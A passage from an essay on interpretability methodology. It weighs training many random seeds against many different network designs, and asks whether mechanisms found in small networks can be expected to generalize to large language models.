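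Bouthillier and colleagues found something similar when they estimated a training procedure's average performance on five tasks. When they varied only the starting weights, up to 100 runs estimated the average about as well as two fully independent runs, even on the task where this helped most. When they varied the data and everything else except the search for good settings, the runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task, and needed no more computing. They recommend varying as many things as possible. The case for variety should be stronger for the broader question of whether a finding applies to other designs.

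The correlation also depends on the property being measured. Pythia networks of the same size usually had similar overall accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. More seeds therefore help more with claims about particular answers than with claims about overall accuracy.

A researcher with enough computing for fifty small networks should usually train two or three seeds of many designs, and vary the task and the data as well. Training only one seed of each design is risky. Both of the Pythia runs with loss spikes had 410 million parameters, so someone who trained only one network of that size would have had a one in five chance of studying a run with a spike. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes multiple seeds among the features of an ideal model organism for interpretability. Multiple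 seeds help catch such cases, but they do little to show how widely a finding applies. Training many seeds of one design is worthwhile when the question is about seeds, such as how often training fails.

Averaging over even fifty independent designs can't correct for a difference between small networks and large ones if all the designs are small. It only reduces random error. Some of the designs should therefore be as large as the researcher's resources allow, to give the researcher a chance of detecting any trend with size.

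### Two objections

One small network can disprove a claim that was supposed to cover both small and large networks. Small networks can also support some practical predictions about large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used networks of various sizes to select training text for a network of 760 million parameters. Even the smallest, with 125 million parameters, selected text that made the large network much better at two language tasks than randomly chosen text did. The full benefit remained when training the smaller network took as little as a quarter of the computing needed to train the large one. Engineers have also successfully copied learning rates from small networks to large ones across a much bigger gap in size.

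But these successes all involve networks that do the same sort of task as their targets, and most concern coarse quantities such as overall performance. None involves a network that only adds. A sceptic could accept them all and still reasonably doubt that we can learn how Mistral Large 4 does anything in particular from the adding network's mechanism.

Others hold the opposite view, that because a small trained network is a trained network, we should expect its properties to carry over to others unless somebody gives a reason why not. Biologists sometimes reason similarly. Levy and Currie quote a genetics textbook according to which there is no need to study the basic phenomena of genetics afresh in every species. Geneticists were justified in assuming this, however, because they had found the same phenomena in species after species, and evolutionary theory explains why they did.

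Assuming that one network resembles another only because they belong to the same kind would also lead to contradictory predictions. GPT-2 small, the half-billion-parameter Qwen network and Llama 3.1-8B are all transformers trained to predict text, but they answer 0, 37 and 96 per cent of two-digit additions correctly, respectively. Someone who made this assumption about a fourth transformer would predict a different accuracy depending on which of the three they had studied first.

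A more modest default is reasonable where there is a record of successful predictions. Attention heads that attend to the previous token formed at nearly the same point in training in all 36 Pythia networks that Trott tested. Anyone who trains another Pythia network should expect the same, and a person who expects otherwise should explain why. Most of the mechanisms found in small networks have no such record.

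Trott also considers whether automated tools will make the question unnecessary by letting researchers examine each new network directly. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of which networks are alike, and in what respects, to interpret the results.
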